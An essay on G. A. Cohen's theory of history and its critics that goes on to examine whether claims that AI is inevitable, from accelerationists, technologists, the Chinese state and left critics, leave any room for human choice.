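Marx's late letters on Russia raise a related difficulty. As Joshua Cohen reconstructs them, Marx thought that farming had reached a point where further progress required people to pool land, tools and labour on a larger scale. They could do this voluntarily, under threat of violence, or because they had no other way to live. English peasants already held small private plots, so the realistic path was for them to lose their land and work for wages on bigger farms. Russian villages held land in common, so Marx thought they might reach the larger scale without capitalism. If so, the state of the productive forces explains why England moved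 to larger-scale farming, but the earlier pattern of ownership explains why that farming was capitalist.

Events in Russia gave Marx's suggestion little support. Eighteen years after the later of these letters, Lenin reported that capitalist farming was spreading there anyway, and called the communal peasantry its "deepest and most durable foundation". But Russia was a single case in a world that already contained capitalist powers, so it can't show what would have happened without them. Brenner's central point still stands: intelligence and need do not give everyone a reason to innovate, and a society's technology can improve slowly for centuries even when everyone in it acts sensibly.

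### Elster on missing mechanisms

Jon Elster judged that Cohen's book "sets a new standard for Marxist philosophy", as quoted in the review article *Cohen, Marx and the Primacy Thesis* (1981). His main objection was to the book's functional explanations. Elster argued that if relations of production exist because they help the productive forces to develop, one has to show how that benefit creates or sustains them, since a good fit between the two can have some other cause.

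A survey might find that factories whose workers would benefit most from a canteen usually have one. The benefit may be the reason, if managers noticed that hungry workers were slow. But large firms may simply be more likely to build on cheap land far from shops and to have money for impressive buildings, including canteens. The workers who most need canteens would then have them, but their need would not be the reason. Only evidence about how firms came to build canteens can distinguish the two explanations.

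Cohen answered with his example of birds' bones before Darwin. Levine and Wright took a position between the two men, accepting such an explanation if a suitable mechanism could plausibly exist, even if nobody understood it in detail. They thought Cohen failed this easier test, because the obvious mechanism is a rising class with the power to change society, and the growth of productive forces doesn't guarantee that a rising class will have that power.

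Cohen later explained the mechanism through individual choice. People favour economic arrangements that let them get what they need with less work, and their separate choices add up to a change of system. Chibber objects that people rarely get to choose between economic systems, and may not even know that an alternative is available. He adds that once a system exists, the people who hold power in it have reasons to defend it that are unrelated to productivity.

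Even if people do choose in this way, Cohen's theory faces a further problem. To explain why a society has its particular relations, Cohen needed what Levine and Wright call the Optimality Thesis, the claim that the new relations will be the best available for further growth. Satz (1987), in *Freedom Rising*, points out that several kinds of relations might serve growth equally well while differing greatly in how much freedom they allow. The productive forces would then not determine which of these relations people live under. Chibber adds that if new relations need only be good enough, the range of possible successors widens further and the outcome of class struggle decides among them. Levine, Wright and the philosopher Elliott Sober later defended a weaker theory of this sort, which Chibber considers more plausible but in practice a theory of class struggle.

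The dispute between Cohen and Elster over what counts as an explanation matters less for forecasts. Someone who has seen an economy adapt to its technology many times may reasonably believe that this was not a coincidence. To predict that it will adapt again, they also need a reason to think that the cause is still present, which is hard to judge without knowing what the cause was.

### Whether machines already carry social relations

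None of these critics disputed Cohen's distinction between productive forces and relations of production, but Sayers (1984), in *Marxism and the Dialectical Method*, objected to the way he drew it. Sayers thought Cohen's analytic methods break a society into parts and treat each as if its nature didn't depend on the rest. The dialectical method that Marx took from Hegel treats things as essentially connected, so a machine is a productive force only where people stand in the relations needed to build, run and maintain it. Cooperation also creates powers that no individual has. Sayers illustrates this with a remark of Napoleon's, cited by Engels, that two Mameluke horsemen could beat three Frenchmen, but a thousand disciplined Frenchmen beat fifteen hundred Mamelukes.

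In the 2000 edition of *Karl Marx's theory of history* (1978), Cohen replied to defenders of dialectic in general that nobody had ever used the word clearly to name a rival to the analytical method. That reply is dismissive, but he had a better answer to the cavalry example. One can describe how the French cavalry were organised without saying who owned the horses. Cohen likewise separated how people work together from who controls the work, and he counted only the second among his relations of production. Sayers shows that productive power depends on organisation, which is compatible with Cohen's theory.

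Some writers on the labour process raised a more damaging objection, that ownership influences the design of machines. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the American Marxist Harry Braverman described how managers took the planning of work away from workers and gave them simpler tasks, which made them cheaper to hire and easier to control. Machinery could extend this division between planning work and doing it. The Italian Marxist Raniero Panzieri had argued in 1961 that capitalist control was part of how factory technology had developed. He was criticising socialists who saw that technology as neutral progress that a workers' government could simply take over. If Braverman and Panzieri are right, relations of production help to explain what the productive forces are like, as well as how fast they grow.

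The historian David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) gives a detailed case from the history of automatic machine tools in the United States. After the Second World War, there were at least two ways to automate the cutting of metal parts. In record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape, and the machine then repeated them. In numerical control, a programmer worked out the movements from the drawings and prepared instructions away from the shop floor. Record-playback kept production dependent on the machinist's skill, while numerical control offered managers a way to move that skill into an office they ran. The US Air Force paid for much of the development of numerical control, which became the standard. Noble argued that this result was not due to technical merit alone, but was also influenced by managers' wish for control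 and the military's requirements.

Numerical control did have technical advantages. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curved surfaces that a machinist could hardly cut by hand, let alone record. A defender of Cohen could add that the Primacy Thesis allows relations some influence on forces, and that both designs would have raised output. So the case counts against the form claim, that automatic machine tools were bound to take the form they did, but it doesn't refute the claim that they were bound to arrive. Cohen conceded something similar in his complaint about capitalism, because he thought relations of production determine whether a labour-saving invention gives people more goods or more free time.

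### Cohen's later reservations

G. A. Cohen came to think that Marx had neglected people's basic need to know who they are, which they try to meet through religions, nations and communities. Joshua Cohen thinks religion has more to do with whether life has any meaning or hope. Either need could lead people to care about things besides producing more with less effort.

The restricted historical materialism of the 1980s was partly a response to this. It still predicts that people will change how they see themselves if productive growth requires it, but it is much less ambitious as an explanation. It keeps what G. A. Cohen called the "master claim", that the human situation itself produces a tendency for productive power to grow. Joshua Cohen's ditch problem and Brenner's argument about peasants threaten that claim most directly, so restricting the theory doesn't protect it.

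Joshua Cohen found that an even more modest version, which he called minimalism, explained too little to be of much interest. G. A. Cohen had accepted that serfdom was probably no better suited than slavery to the productive forces of its time. Minimalism therefore cannot explain why serfdom replaced slavery in the late Roman Empire, although the change mattered greatly to the people who lived through it. G. A. Cohen's revised idea of fettering was also vague. He suggested that one might judge an economy by the standard of living it makes possible instead of its gross national product, but he did not settle whether more pay for more work is an improvement, or how to compare a higher average with a higher minimum.

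In *History, Labour and Freedom* (1988), Cohen wrote that he did not believe the theory was false but was no longer sure how to tell whether it was true. By 1995 he was writing of Marxism that "its shell is cracked and crumbling" (quoted in Roberts, *Analytical Marxism*). The shell was its factual claims about history, and what remained was a set of values and proposals for realising them. Cohen thought two of those claims had failed, since the working class had not become the united force Marx expected and the limits of the natural environment made unlimited abundance unlikely. He concluded that socialists could no longer rely on history to achieve their goals and would have to argue that those goals were just, so he turned to moral and political philosophy.

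### Which objections apply to other arguments from rationality

Many arguments that a technology is inevitable use the same reasoning as Cohen's: people are rational and the technology would give them something they want, so it will come. The objections apply to these arguments to different degrees.

- Joshua Cohen's objection applies where the people who want a technology must cooperate to get it, as with a shared ditch. It has less force where one company can build the technology and keep enough of the profit. In that case the people who would rather not have the technology face the ditch problem, because they have to cooperate to stop it.
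- Levine and Wright's distinction between interests and capacities applies to every argument of this kind, though it doesn't always favour the sceptic. A widespread wish for a technology doesn't ensure that anyone can build it, and a widespread wish to prevent it doesn't ensure that anyone can do that either. The argument has to say who has the money, skill and legal authority.
- Brenner's objection defeats any argument that relies on human nature alone. It leaves room for one that starts from competitive markets, where firms that don't innovate lose customers. That argument holds only as long as the competition does, and governments can alter the terms on which firms compete.
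- Elster's demand for a mechanism applies to claims that society will adopt a technology because it is useful. Someone who can name the likely builders, their motives and their sources of funds has met it.
- Satz's point about equally good alternatives and Noble's history of machine tools both weaken the form claim. They leave the arrival claim untouched, because a need that somebody is certain to meet may still have several possible solutions.

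Sayers's objection matters least here, because a person can predict that a machine will arrive and still accept that it will need people and institutions to run it.

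## Whether an inevitable outcome leaves a reason to act

Critics of Marxism have long asked why anyone should struggle for socialism if it is inevitable. In the 1890s the German legal philosopher Rudolf Stammler compared socialists to people who form a party to bring about an eclipse of the moon. The same objection appears in an article in Mises Daily, a libertarian publication. Socialists saw this problem too. In *Prediction and Politics*, MacIntyre (1963) complained that socialists, who had begun by telling working people that the existing order was not inevitable, too often ended up telling them that its overthrow was inevitable.

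Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Socialism is inevitable.
2. If an outcome is inevitable, it will occur whatever people do.
3. If it will occur whatever people do, nobody's efforts make any difference to it.
4. Struggling for socialism is costly, so it is worth doing only if it makes a difference.
5. Therefore nobody has a reason to struggle for socialism.

An opponent of socialism could write "against" in place of "for" and conclude that resistance is pointless too.

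Some Marxists reject the first premise. Gasper, in *Is Marxism deterministic?*, treats "inevitable" in the *Communist Manifesto* as a rhetorical flourish, because Marx and Engels had written a few pages earlier that class struggle can also end in "the common ruin of the contending classes". This reading removes the puzzle only by giving up the doctrine that Kautsky and Plekhanov taught.

Fatalism comes from the second premise, which is true of eclipses. Plekhanov called Stammler's example supremely absurd because human action is not among the causes of an eclipse, so only the inmates of a lunatic asylum would plan to assist one. A revolution is different because human action is certainly among its causes.

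### Cohen's answer

G. A. Cohen developed this reply in "Historical Inevitability and Revolutionary Agency", an essay in *History, Labour, and Freedom* (1988). He argued that an outcome may be inevitable because enough people have reason to bring it about. He had already made the point briefly in 1978, in his remark about what rational people are "bound, predictably, to do". A river town whose residents fill sandbags every spring will almost certainly stay dry this year, but only because they fill them. If socialism is inevitable in that way, the second premise is false.

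The answer is only as good as the evidence that enough people have such reasons and will act on them. According to Roberts, by the mid-1990s Cohen thought that historical materialism offered nothing very interesting on who would bring about socialism or by what strategy. Without such an account, a socialist can still explain in what sense the revolution would be inevitable, but has little reason to believe that it is.

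### One person among many

Even if enough people will act, any one of them may wonder whether the others could manage alone. One resident of the river town can stay in bed without causing a flood. Changing the second premise to "if enough others will act, the outcome will occur whatever I do" makes the argument work again for a single person and removes its fatalism.

Plekhanov saw part of this. He conceded that even if human action helped cause eclipses, nobody would join in if they were sure the eclipse would happen without them. He thought that people who join a movement they expect to win must regard their own activity as an indispensable link in the chain of causes. But in a movement of millions, hardly anyone's activity is indispensable. The philosopher William Shaw judged Plekhanov's treatment of free will and determinism unsatisfactory, though he also thought the issue largely irrelevant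 to Marxism.

An example shows how the difficulty grows with confidence in the outcome. A factory has 100 workers, and a strike will succeed if at least 60 of them join. Success is worth 50 days' wages to every worker, whether or not they join, and joining costs 2 days' wages. Anna, one of the workers, has to decide without knowing what the other 99 will do. The table gives the strike's chances, assuming the others decide independently of one another and of her.

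| Chance that each of the others joins | Strike succeeds if Anna stays at work | Strike succeeds if Anna joins |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 60% | 49.5% | 57.6% |
| 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

When the result is in doubt, Anna raises the chance of success by about 8 percentage points by joining the strike. That is worth 4 days' wages to her, twice what striking costs her. When success is almost certain or almost impossible, her joining is worth far less than an hour's pay. If she cares only about her own wages, she should strike only when the result is in doubt.

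The certainty in the bottom row is also unstable. If all 100 workers believe that four in five of their colleagues will strike, and all of them reason as Anna does, then nobody strikes and the forecast is wrong. MacIntyre gave the example of the pig cycle, which economists could predict only as long as pig breeders didn't see the pattern. Between the wars, many British smallholders started breeding pigs when pork was expensive. They produced so much that the price fell, and they gave up at about the same time, so the price rose again. MacIntyre thought that capitalists had likewise come to understand the business cycle and had ended slumps. He was writing during the long post-war boom, and later recessions proved him wrong about slumps, but he was right that people can change an economic pattern once they understand it.

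Anna's temptation is known as free riding. The families with the silted ditch faced it too, and it doesn't depend on inevitability. Bertram and Carling (2016), in *Zabrnięcie w rewolucję*, note that right-wing critics have long used the free-rider problem to ridicule the Marxist theory of revolution, and that it is especially awkward for Analytical Marxists, Cohen's school, because they use rational choice theory themselves. Telling workers that victory is certain strengthens their temptation to free ride.

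Anna may still have good reasons to strike. She may think it unfair to take a rise that other people went on strike to win. Her example may persuade workmates to join, in which case the table understates her influence by treating their decisions as independent of hers. Or her help may bring success sooner. Marx gave this last reason in the preface to *Capital*, where he wrote that a society cannot skip the phases of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". If the old order ruins lives every year, ending it a year earlier is worth a great deal, even if its end is inevitable. People who think that advanced AI is inevitable can likewise either hasten it or wait for others to build it. The replaceability argument, that abstaining is pointless because someone else will do the same thing, is the reverse of Anna's reason for staying at work.

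### Politics as midwifery

Marx's remark about birth-pangs draws on an image he used repeatedly, including in the 1859 Preface, where a new order matures "in the womb" of the old society. Cohen called this image the obstetric motif in Marxism and criticised it in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), which grew out of his 1996 Gifford Lectures.

The midwife image explains why people would work towards an outcome they consider inevitable, since births can go badly without a midwife. But a midwife doesn't design the baby or decide whether anyone ought to have it. According to Commonweal's summary, Cohen complained that Marxists took little interest in moral arguments for equality because they expected equality to arrive anyway. They also neglected to plan for it. Marx had declined to write recipes for the cookshops of the future, and Cohen replied that without recipes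 we have no reason to think we will get food we like. Jacobin adds that this neglect arguably had terrible consequences in the state socialist experiments of the twentieth century, when revolutionaries in power had to build institutions they had hardly thought about.

According to Jacobin, Cohen noted that Marx and Engels tended to imagine a single new society growing inside the old one, and so did not ask which of several possible successors would be best. If Satz is right that several kinds of economic relations might serve growth equally well, people have to make that choice themselves.

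The philosopher Karl Popper had made a related charge decades earlier in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He used "historicism" for the view that social science should aim to predict the course of history by discovering its patterns or laws. He argued that a historicist can regard only "social midwifery" as fully reasonable politics, meaning action that helps along changes that are coming anyway. Popper also argued that such prediction is impossible, because the course of history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can predict by rational methods today what people will discover only tomorrow. This is a strong objection to detailed forecasts of future societies. It is a weaker objection to the Development Thesis, because someone can expect people to keep finding more productive techniques without knowing what they will be.

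### What the belief did to the socialist movement

Karl Kautsky thought that socialism required workers to act. In his commentary on the German Social Democrats' 1891 programme, he mocked the idea that a good fairy would bring about the revolution without their help. He thought economic development would compel them to rise, which is close to Cohen's answer. However, he also described his party as revolutionary but not a party that makes revolutions, and wrote that it could no more create a revolution than its opponents could prevent one. While it waited, it would organise workers and contest elections.

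MacIntyre thought that this outlook suited the party's officials well, because the certainty that socialism would come later excused their routine work in the present. In Russia, the Mensheviks concluded that socialists had to wait for capitalism to develop, while Lenin and Trotsky refused to wait. MacIntyre saw a recurring pattern in which Marxists relied on inevitability for a while, then reacted against it by acting without regard for what circumstances allowed. He traced the mechanical idea of inevitability to Engels. Jacobin's *Friedrich Engels Showed Us How We Can Make History* (2026) disputes this, arguing that conscious human agency was central to Engels's understanding of history.

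Waiting can be sensible if the time for action hasn't come. John Molyneux, a British Marxist, quotes a passage Marx wrote in November 1850, after the defeat of the 1848 revolutions. Marx said that a new revolution was possible only after a new economic crisis, but was just as certain as the crisis. Someone who believed this would save their strength during a boom and prepare for the slump, but would have less excuse for waiting once the slump came.

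A belief in necessary stages could also lead people to tolerate harm during those stages. Some members of the Second International defended a "socialist" colonial policy by arguing that backward societies had to develop their productive forces. Left Voice quotes Eduard Bernstein, a leading German Social Democrat, telling a meeting of the International: "The colonies are there; we must come to terms with that." He concluded from the colonies' existence that socialists shouldn't try to abandon them.

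The Italian Communist Antonio Gramsci (1932), writing in a fascist prison, argued in *The Study of Philosophy and of Historical Materialism* that when a movement has lost the initiative and keeps being defeated, determinism becomes "a formidable power of moral resistance". Its members can tell themselves that they have lost for now but that the nature of things favors them. He thought their will was still active, though they disguised it as faith in history. He compared them to Calvinists, who believed that God had already decided who would be saved, yet worked hard in business. The sociologist Max Weber had suggested that Calvinists did this because they saw worldly success as a sign that they were among the saved.

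But Gramsci thought the same belief became a danger once a subordinate group had to lead. When intellectuals turned it into a considered philosophy, it caused passivity and self-satisfaction. He proposed that Marxists give fatalism a funeral eulogy, acknowledging its past usefulness, and then bury it "with all honors".

The German critic Walter Benjamin was harsher. His theses on history, written in exile in early 1940, appear in English with some of his notes in *On the Concept of History & Paralipomena* (2006). In the eleventh thesis, he argued that nothing had corrupted the German working class so much as the belief that it was "moving with the current". Workers took technological development for the current, and this easily led them to treat factory work as a political achievement in itself. Benjamin objected that this view recognised only progress in mastering nature and ignored the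 ways society was going backwards. In one note, he compared the Social Democrats' idea of time to an anteroom where people could wait calmly for a revolutionary situation to arrive. Popper made a similar accusation against the Communists in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), claiming that they had not fought when the fascists seized power because they expected fascism to be brief and to speed up the workers' revolution.

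### Judgements and evidence

These writers knew the movement well, but most of them were trying to explain a disaster and could easily have blamed the doctrine for what had other causes. The German Social Democrats had newspapers, buildings and union funds that a failed uprising would have put at risk. By 1933 they also faced mass unemployment and a bitter feud with the Communists. None of these writers compared the German party with a similar one that lacked the doctrine.

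The obvious reply is that movements confident of victory also organised millions of people. Between 1878 and 1890, while Bismarck's laws banned the German Social Democrats' organisations, the party's vote grew from under half a million to more than 1.4 million. In 1912 it won about 4.25 million votes, more than any other party, and by 1914 it had roughly a million members. Whatever its other effects, the belief in inevitability did not stop these people from voting or joining. The growth under the ban fits Gramsci's view that such a belief helps a movement endure setbacks.

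It doesn't prove him right, since German industry was expanding quickly and creating many more of the workers the party appealed to. The British Labour Party, founded in 1900, grew to form a government in 1924 without adopting a Marxist theory of history. It didn't start a revolution either, which suggests that the German party might have been just as cautious without Kautsky's doctrine. The record rules out the idea that believers in inevitability always become passive, but it can't show how much the belief increased or reduced their energy.

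Believing that an outcome is inevitable can lead people to act or discourage them from acting, depending on whether they welcome the outcome and whether they think their own actions matter. A socialist who expects victory and thinks her work will bring it nearer can accept years of defeat, because she doesn't expect her sacrifices to be wasted. If she thinks others will win without her, she can stay at home and still look forward to socialism. An employer who dreads socialism has a reason to give up, or to leave the country with his money, if he thinks nothing he does will matter. If he thinks he can still delay socialism or soften its terms, he has a reason to fight harder or to offer his workers a better deal.

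## Claims from the left and the right that AI cannot be stopped

In a speech in January 1848, Marx said he supported free trade because it would hasten the social revolution. Some of his modern readers support technology for the same reason. *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (Noys, 2025) defines accelerationism as a cultural movement that embraces technology and abstract thinking to "punch through to a postcapitalist future". Benjamin Noys coined the term as a critic of the movement, and he thinks it has faded, especially on the left. On the right, its best-known successors are investors and engineers who want more capitalism.

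### Nick Land and the shortage of time

Nick Land, an English philosopher who taught at Warwick in the 1990s, wrote in 1994 that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future." He describes capital as a process that drives itself. Profits pay for machines, the machines raise profits, and those profits pay for better machines. People take part in this loop without directing it, and he doesn't expect it to serve them.

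In another early essay, Land called the history of capitalism an invasion from the future by artificial intelligence. Blaze Media remarks in a profile of him that time-travelling AI is a fine subject for science fiction. A more sober reading is that competition rewards whatever makes production more intelligent, and so leads to machine intelligence whether or not anybody sets out to build it.

Land's more original argument is that technological change leaves people less and less time to deliberate. He begins *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) by advising anyone who wants an opinion on the subject to form one quickly. He argues that people mistake the opportunity to deliberate for "an historical constant, rather than a variable". In a passage that Patheos' *Christianity and Christchurch* (2019) quotes, he predicts that people will eventually say they have to do something,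 and that the accelerationist answer can only be "You're finally saying that now?"

This is a futility claim, and it is partly plausible. Suppose a parliament takes three years to pass a law, while a new generation of AI models appears every six months. A law about the abilities of one generation would be six generations out of date when it took effect. A cap on the computing power used for training would last longer, though better algorithms would gradually weaken it. But Land treats the speed of development as fixed. If people can slow it down, they can gain time to think, so his futility claim depends on the pace claim. He supports the pace claim mainly with the feedback loop, and such loops can run out of the inputs that sustain them. According to Blaze Media, accelerationists themselves expect growth to level off eventually, but only long after it is too late to act.

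### Effective accelerationism and the "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement of technologists that began online in 2022. Mother Jones reports that its fans regard faster, profit-driven innovation as "a moral good—and an inevitability". Two of its founders, writing under the pseudonyms Jezos and bayeslord (2022), gave it a basis in physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from "dissipative adaptation", the physicist Jeremy England's idea about how matter can organise itself as it absorbs and releases energy.

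Jezos and bayeslord infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more usable energy and converts it into entropy, roughly disorder. In their account, living things do this, intelligent ones do it better, and companies and states do it on a larger scale. They call capitalism "a form of intelligence" that finds energy and uses it for civilisation. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and help speed up the process.

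The word "exponentially" comes from a real result. Suppose a small system, in surroundings at temperature T, goes through a sequence of changes and gives off heat Q. The chance of that sequence, divided by the chance that the system would retrace it from the end, is e^(Q/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. If Q is ten times kT, the ratio is about 22,000. Processes that give off a lot of heat are therefore very hard to undo. But the formula compares a process only with its own reverse, so it can't be used to rank different possible futures.

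Thermodynamics also doesn't set a speed, so it doesn't support the pace claim. Burning dry logs would release a lot of heat, and nobody has seen smoke and ash turn back into logs, but the logs can sit in a shed for decades if nobody lights them. Thermodynamics doesn't support the form claim either, since a forest fire turns usable energy into waste heat just as a data centre does. Even if the universe did favour AI, that wouldn't make AI good. A reader's comment beneath the notes illustrates this with a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back.

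The notes also contain a better argument, based on competition. Jezos and bayeslord cite a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, which holds that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. They think central control reduces variety among companies and institutions, so a tightly regulated society will eventually lose to one that experiments freely. This resembles the selection mechanism that Cohen used to explain the spread of factories. But the argument depends on there being a freer rival. If every society able to build advanced AI accepted the same restrictions, there would be no freer society to outperform the rest. Fitness is also a poor measure of benefit, because a company can grow by leaving other people to bear the damage it does.

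The start-up Mechanize has developed the argument from competition in more detail. Jezos and bayeslord concede that heavy regulation "slows down progress", which contradicts the pace claim. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that effective accelerationists fear public concern about technology could "extinguish the light of tech itself". People who fear that don't think technology is unstoppable, at least over the period they care about.

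### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen runs a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" for the combination of markets and technology. He argues that new technology lowers prices, which leaves people with money to spend on other things, and that entrepreneurs invent those things because human wants have no limit. He writes that the machine "never ends, but instead spirals continuously upward" and, unlike Land, thinks it serves people.

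Read on its own, that passage is an arrival claim about almost everything, but other passages don't fit it. Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing an AI that would have saved people is a form of murder. Condemning a slowdown makes little sense if nobody could cause one. He also complains that bad ideas "effectively outlawed" nuclear fission. President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000, and the country never built them. So by Andreessen's own account, a rich society rejected a technology that it knew how to build and that would have made it richer.

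Andreessen defines accelerationism as deliberately propelling technology "to ensure the fulfillment of the Law of Accelerating Returns", Ray Kurzweil's principle that technological advances speed up further ones. If that acceleration were inevitable, nobody would need to ensure it. Near the end he quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that the future is "open, not predetermined". The manifesto mostly states what Andreessen wants and whom he blames for obstructing it.

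### Accelerationism and automation on the left

Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek's *Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013) opens with climate breakdown and "a new breed of cataclysm" that existing politics cannot handle. Williams and Srnicek use Marx's idea of fetters to argue that capitalism now holds technology back, or directs it to trivial ends such as slightly better gadgets. They accuse Land of confusing speed with acceleration, because the process he describes is fast but stays within capitalism. They want the left to take over the technology that capitalism has built and put it to other uses.

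Williams and Srnicek wrote that technology would never be enough without political action, and that the future "needs to be constructed", which is hardly an inevitability claim. In their 2015 book *Inventing the Future*, they made full automation a political demand, alongside a shorter working week and a basic income. One reason to demand it was that employers who can hire people cheaply have little incentive to buy machines. Brenner had made a similar point about lords and peasants.

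*Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), by the British journalist Aaron Bastani, comes closer to claiming that the technology will arrive. Bastani argues that technology is making information, energy and labour steadily cheaper. Another digital copy of a song costs almost nothing, and he expects solar power and automation to bring something similar to much of the economy. Companies struggle to profit from things that cost almost nothing to supply, so they create artificial scarcity through patents and monopolies. Bastani treats the technology as already on its way, but he thinks a political movement has to decide who benefits from it. His forecast assumes that many other goods can become almost as cheap to supply as digital songs, but robots still need metal, land and repairs.

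### "New quality productive forces"

The Chinese Communist Party has given AI a place in official Marxism. Xi Jinping introduced the phrase "new quality productive forces" in September 2023 and explained it to the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, in January 2024. He meant productive forces that come from scientific breakthroughs, rather than from more labour and capital, and that raise productivity across the economy. He added that the relations of production must change to suit them. In August 2025, the government called for a revolutionary leap in productive forces and deep changes in relations of production in its guidelines on "AI Plus", its programme for spreading AI through the economy.

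This sounds like Cohen's Primacy Thesis written as an instruction to officials, but it differs in two ways. Cohen's relations of production concern who is in control, while the changes Xi described were mostly reforms of research, markets and education, which leave the party in charge. Cohen's scheme also made a massive surplus the condition for producers to take control themselves, and the doctrine includes no claim that AI will let them do so.

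The Chinese Communist Party treats a worldwide technological revolution as a fact, so its doctrine includes an arrival claim, but it contains no futility claim because its whole purpose is to tell officials how to influence the result. In March 2024, Xi warned officials against rushing into new industries and creating bubbles. *The Stories We Govern By* calls the Chinese approach "strategic determinism", in which AI is indispensable to social stability and modernisation. It also cites a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all present AI as inevitable and disruptive.

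| Who | What drives progress | What they conclude | Claims they make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Capital's feedback loop | People will act too late | All four |
| Jezos and bayeslord | Thermodynamics and competition | People should speed AI up | Arrival, as a long-run tendency |
| Andreessen | Markets and invention | Slowing AI is immoral | Arrival, though he grants that societies have blocked nuclear power |
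| Williams and Srnicek | Political choices, within limits that capitalism sets | The left should redirect technology | None |
| Bastani | Falling costs | A movement should share out the abundance | Arrival |
| Chinese Communist Party | Scientific breakthroughs under state direction | Institutions should adapt | Arrival |

Agreement about arrival therefore settles very little about policy. Only Land concludes that nobody can do anything.

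### Dean and the AI Now Institute

The American political theorist Jodi Dean, a communist, is impatient with people on the left who accept that AI is inevitable. In *The inevitability fetish* (2026), she argues that they ask only for small improvements, such as a basic income cheque. She separates three ideas that people confuse: you can't stop AI, you shouldn't stop it, and you should build it as fast as you can. Nobody can prevent death for ever, for example, but few people conclude that doctors shouldn't postpone it, and it would be monstrous to conclude that there should be more of it.

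Dean calls inevitability a fetish because companies use it "to bring into being the thing whose being it claims is inevitable". AI companies need enormous sums for computing power, data and energy. They raise the money by telling investors that AI is coming regardless, and without the money they couldn't build it. This is a good reason to doubt that AI is inevitable in the way an eclipse is, since an eclipse doesn't depend on investment. But Dean's argument may exaggerate how much the claim helps any one company, because an investor who believes that somebody will build AI still needs a reason to back that company over its rivals.

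Dean also mentions technologies that came and went, such as Concorde and the video recorder. These examples count more against the form claim than the arrival claim, because people still fly and still watch films at home. Her most interesting suggestion is that technological determinism conceals a belief that the strong, by nature, always pursue more strength. On this view, "AI is inevitable" means that people with the power to build it intend to do so. She concludes that leftists who repeat the phrase are "echoing the will and desire of the strong". That may be true, but a prediction that serves the strong can still be correct, because they sometimes get what they want.

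The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, made a related argument in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because AGI is so abstract and its promised benefits so large that it takes priority over every other aim. The institute's example is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who dismissed concerns about AI's effect on the climate because people aren't organised to solve climate change anyway. He reasoned that we should build more data centres and let AI solve it. Opponents can measure a data centre's emissions, but they can't weigh them against promised benefits that have no limit.

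The institute says that talk of AGI also adds a "veneer of inevitability", since if one company doesn't build it another will, and that this gives governments an excuse for inaction. Yet in its own account, US administrations of both parties did act, but only to push American companies ahead, using investment and executive power.

### Whether the critics need AI to be weak

AI Now bases part of its case on doubts about what AI can do. It wrote of the "shallowness of today's AI models" and cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. It also recalled the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent a billion dollars in the 1980s without delivering the advances in AI it had promised.

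Emily Bender, a linguist, relies more heavily on such doubts. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that enthusiasts and people who predict doom promote the same exaggerated picture of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) calls AI a "parlor trick". She argues that chatbots manipulate the forms of language, and that readers imagine a mind behind the words because that is how people make sense of any text. If chatbots do nothing more than this, the machine that people call inevitable is not coming.

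The capability gains since early 2025 count heavily against this argument. AI Now dismissed Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions in many fields, as measuring only a narrow ability to answer closed questions. Phan and colleagues introduced the test in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025) and reported a top model score of 8%. Anthropic reported 74.2%, with tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). AI Now could reply that these are still closed questions. But AI systems have also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, which is hard to reconcile with the view, also cited by AI Now, that they can only remix what people have already made. Whether a system understands its proof has little bearing on whether companies will want to build the next one.

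Some of the critics' other arguments still hold. Bender points out that "AI" covers protein prediction, chess programs, translation and face recognition. A claim that "AI" is inevitable is therefore unclear until the speaker says which system they mean. She adds that these systems are all purpose-built, which is less true now that one model can do many kinds of work. She and Hanna also write that "AI is always people", because the models depend on text that people wrote and on poorly paid workers who label data. An industry that needs so many people's work is open to strikes, lawsuits and laws, however capable its products are.

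Dean's argument doesn't depend on AI being weak, because she holds that AI is about power and not technology. Others can also reject AI's inevitability without thinking it weak. Greater capability makes it more likely that companies can build superintelligence and raises the rewards for trying, but it also gives governments and voters more reason to intervene. Andreessen complains about the restriction of nuclear power, a technology that worked.

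### What two studies of manifestos and essays found

*The Stories We Govern By*, by Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev, compares one text from each of three camps. *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents people who fear that AI will wipe out humanity. Andreessen's manifesto represents the accelerationists. A 2022 statement of research philosophy from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critical scholars who focus on present harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev examined each text's vision of the future, its social values, the role it gives to science, and how much room it leaves for human choice.

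They found that MIRI, DAIR and Andreessen all treat the future of AI as largely fixed unless people adopt the remedy each recommends. MIRI expects catastrophe unless governments halt the development of superintelligence. DAIR expects deeper inequality unless communities resist, and Andreessen expects abundance as long as regulators don't interfere.

The "unless" makes these forecasts conditional, so they aren't inevitability claims. MIRI wants an international "off switch" for AI, which would be pointless if AI were unstoppable. DAIR says outright that people may refuse to build a harmful system. The evidence better supports the narrower finding that each camp presents its own remedy as the only one that could work.

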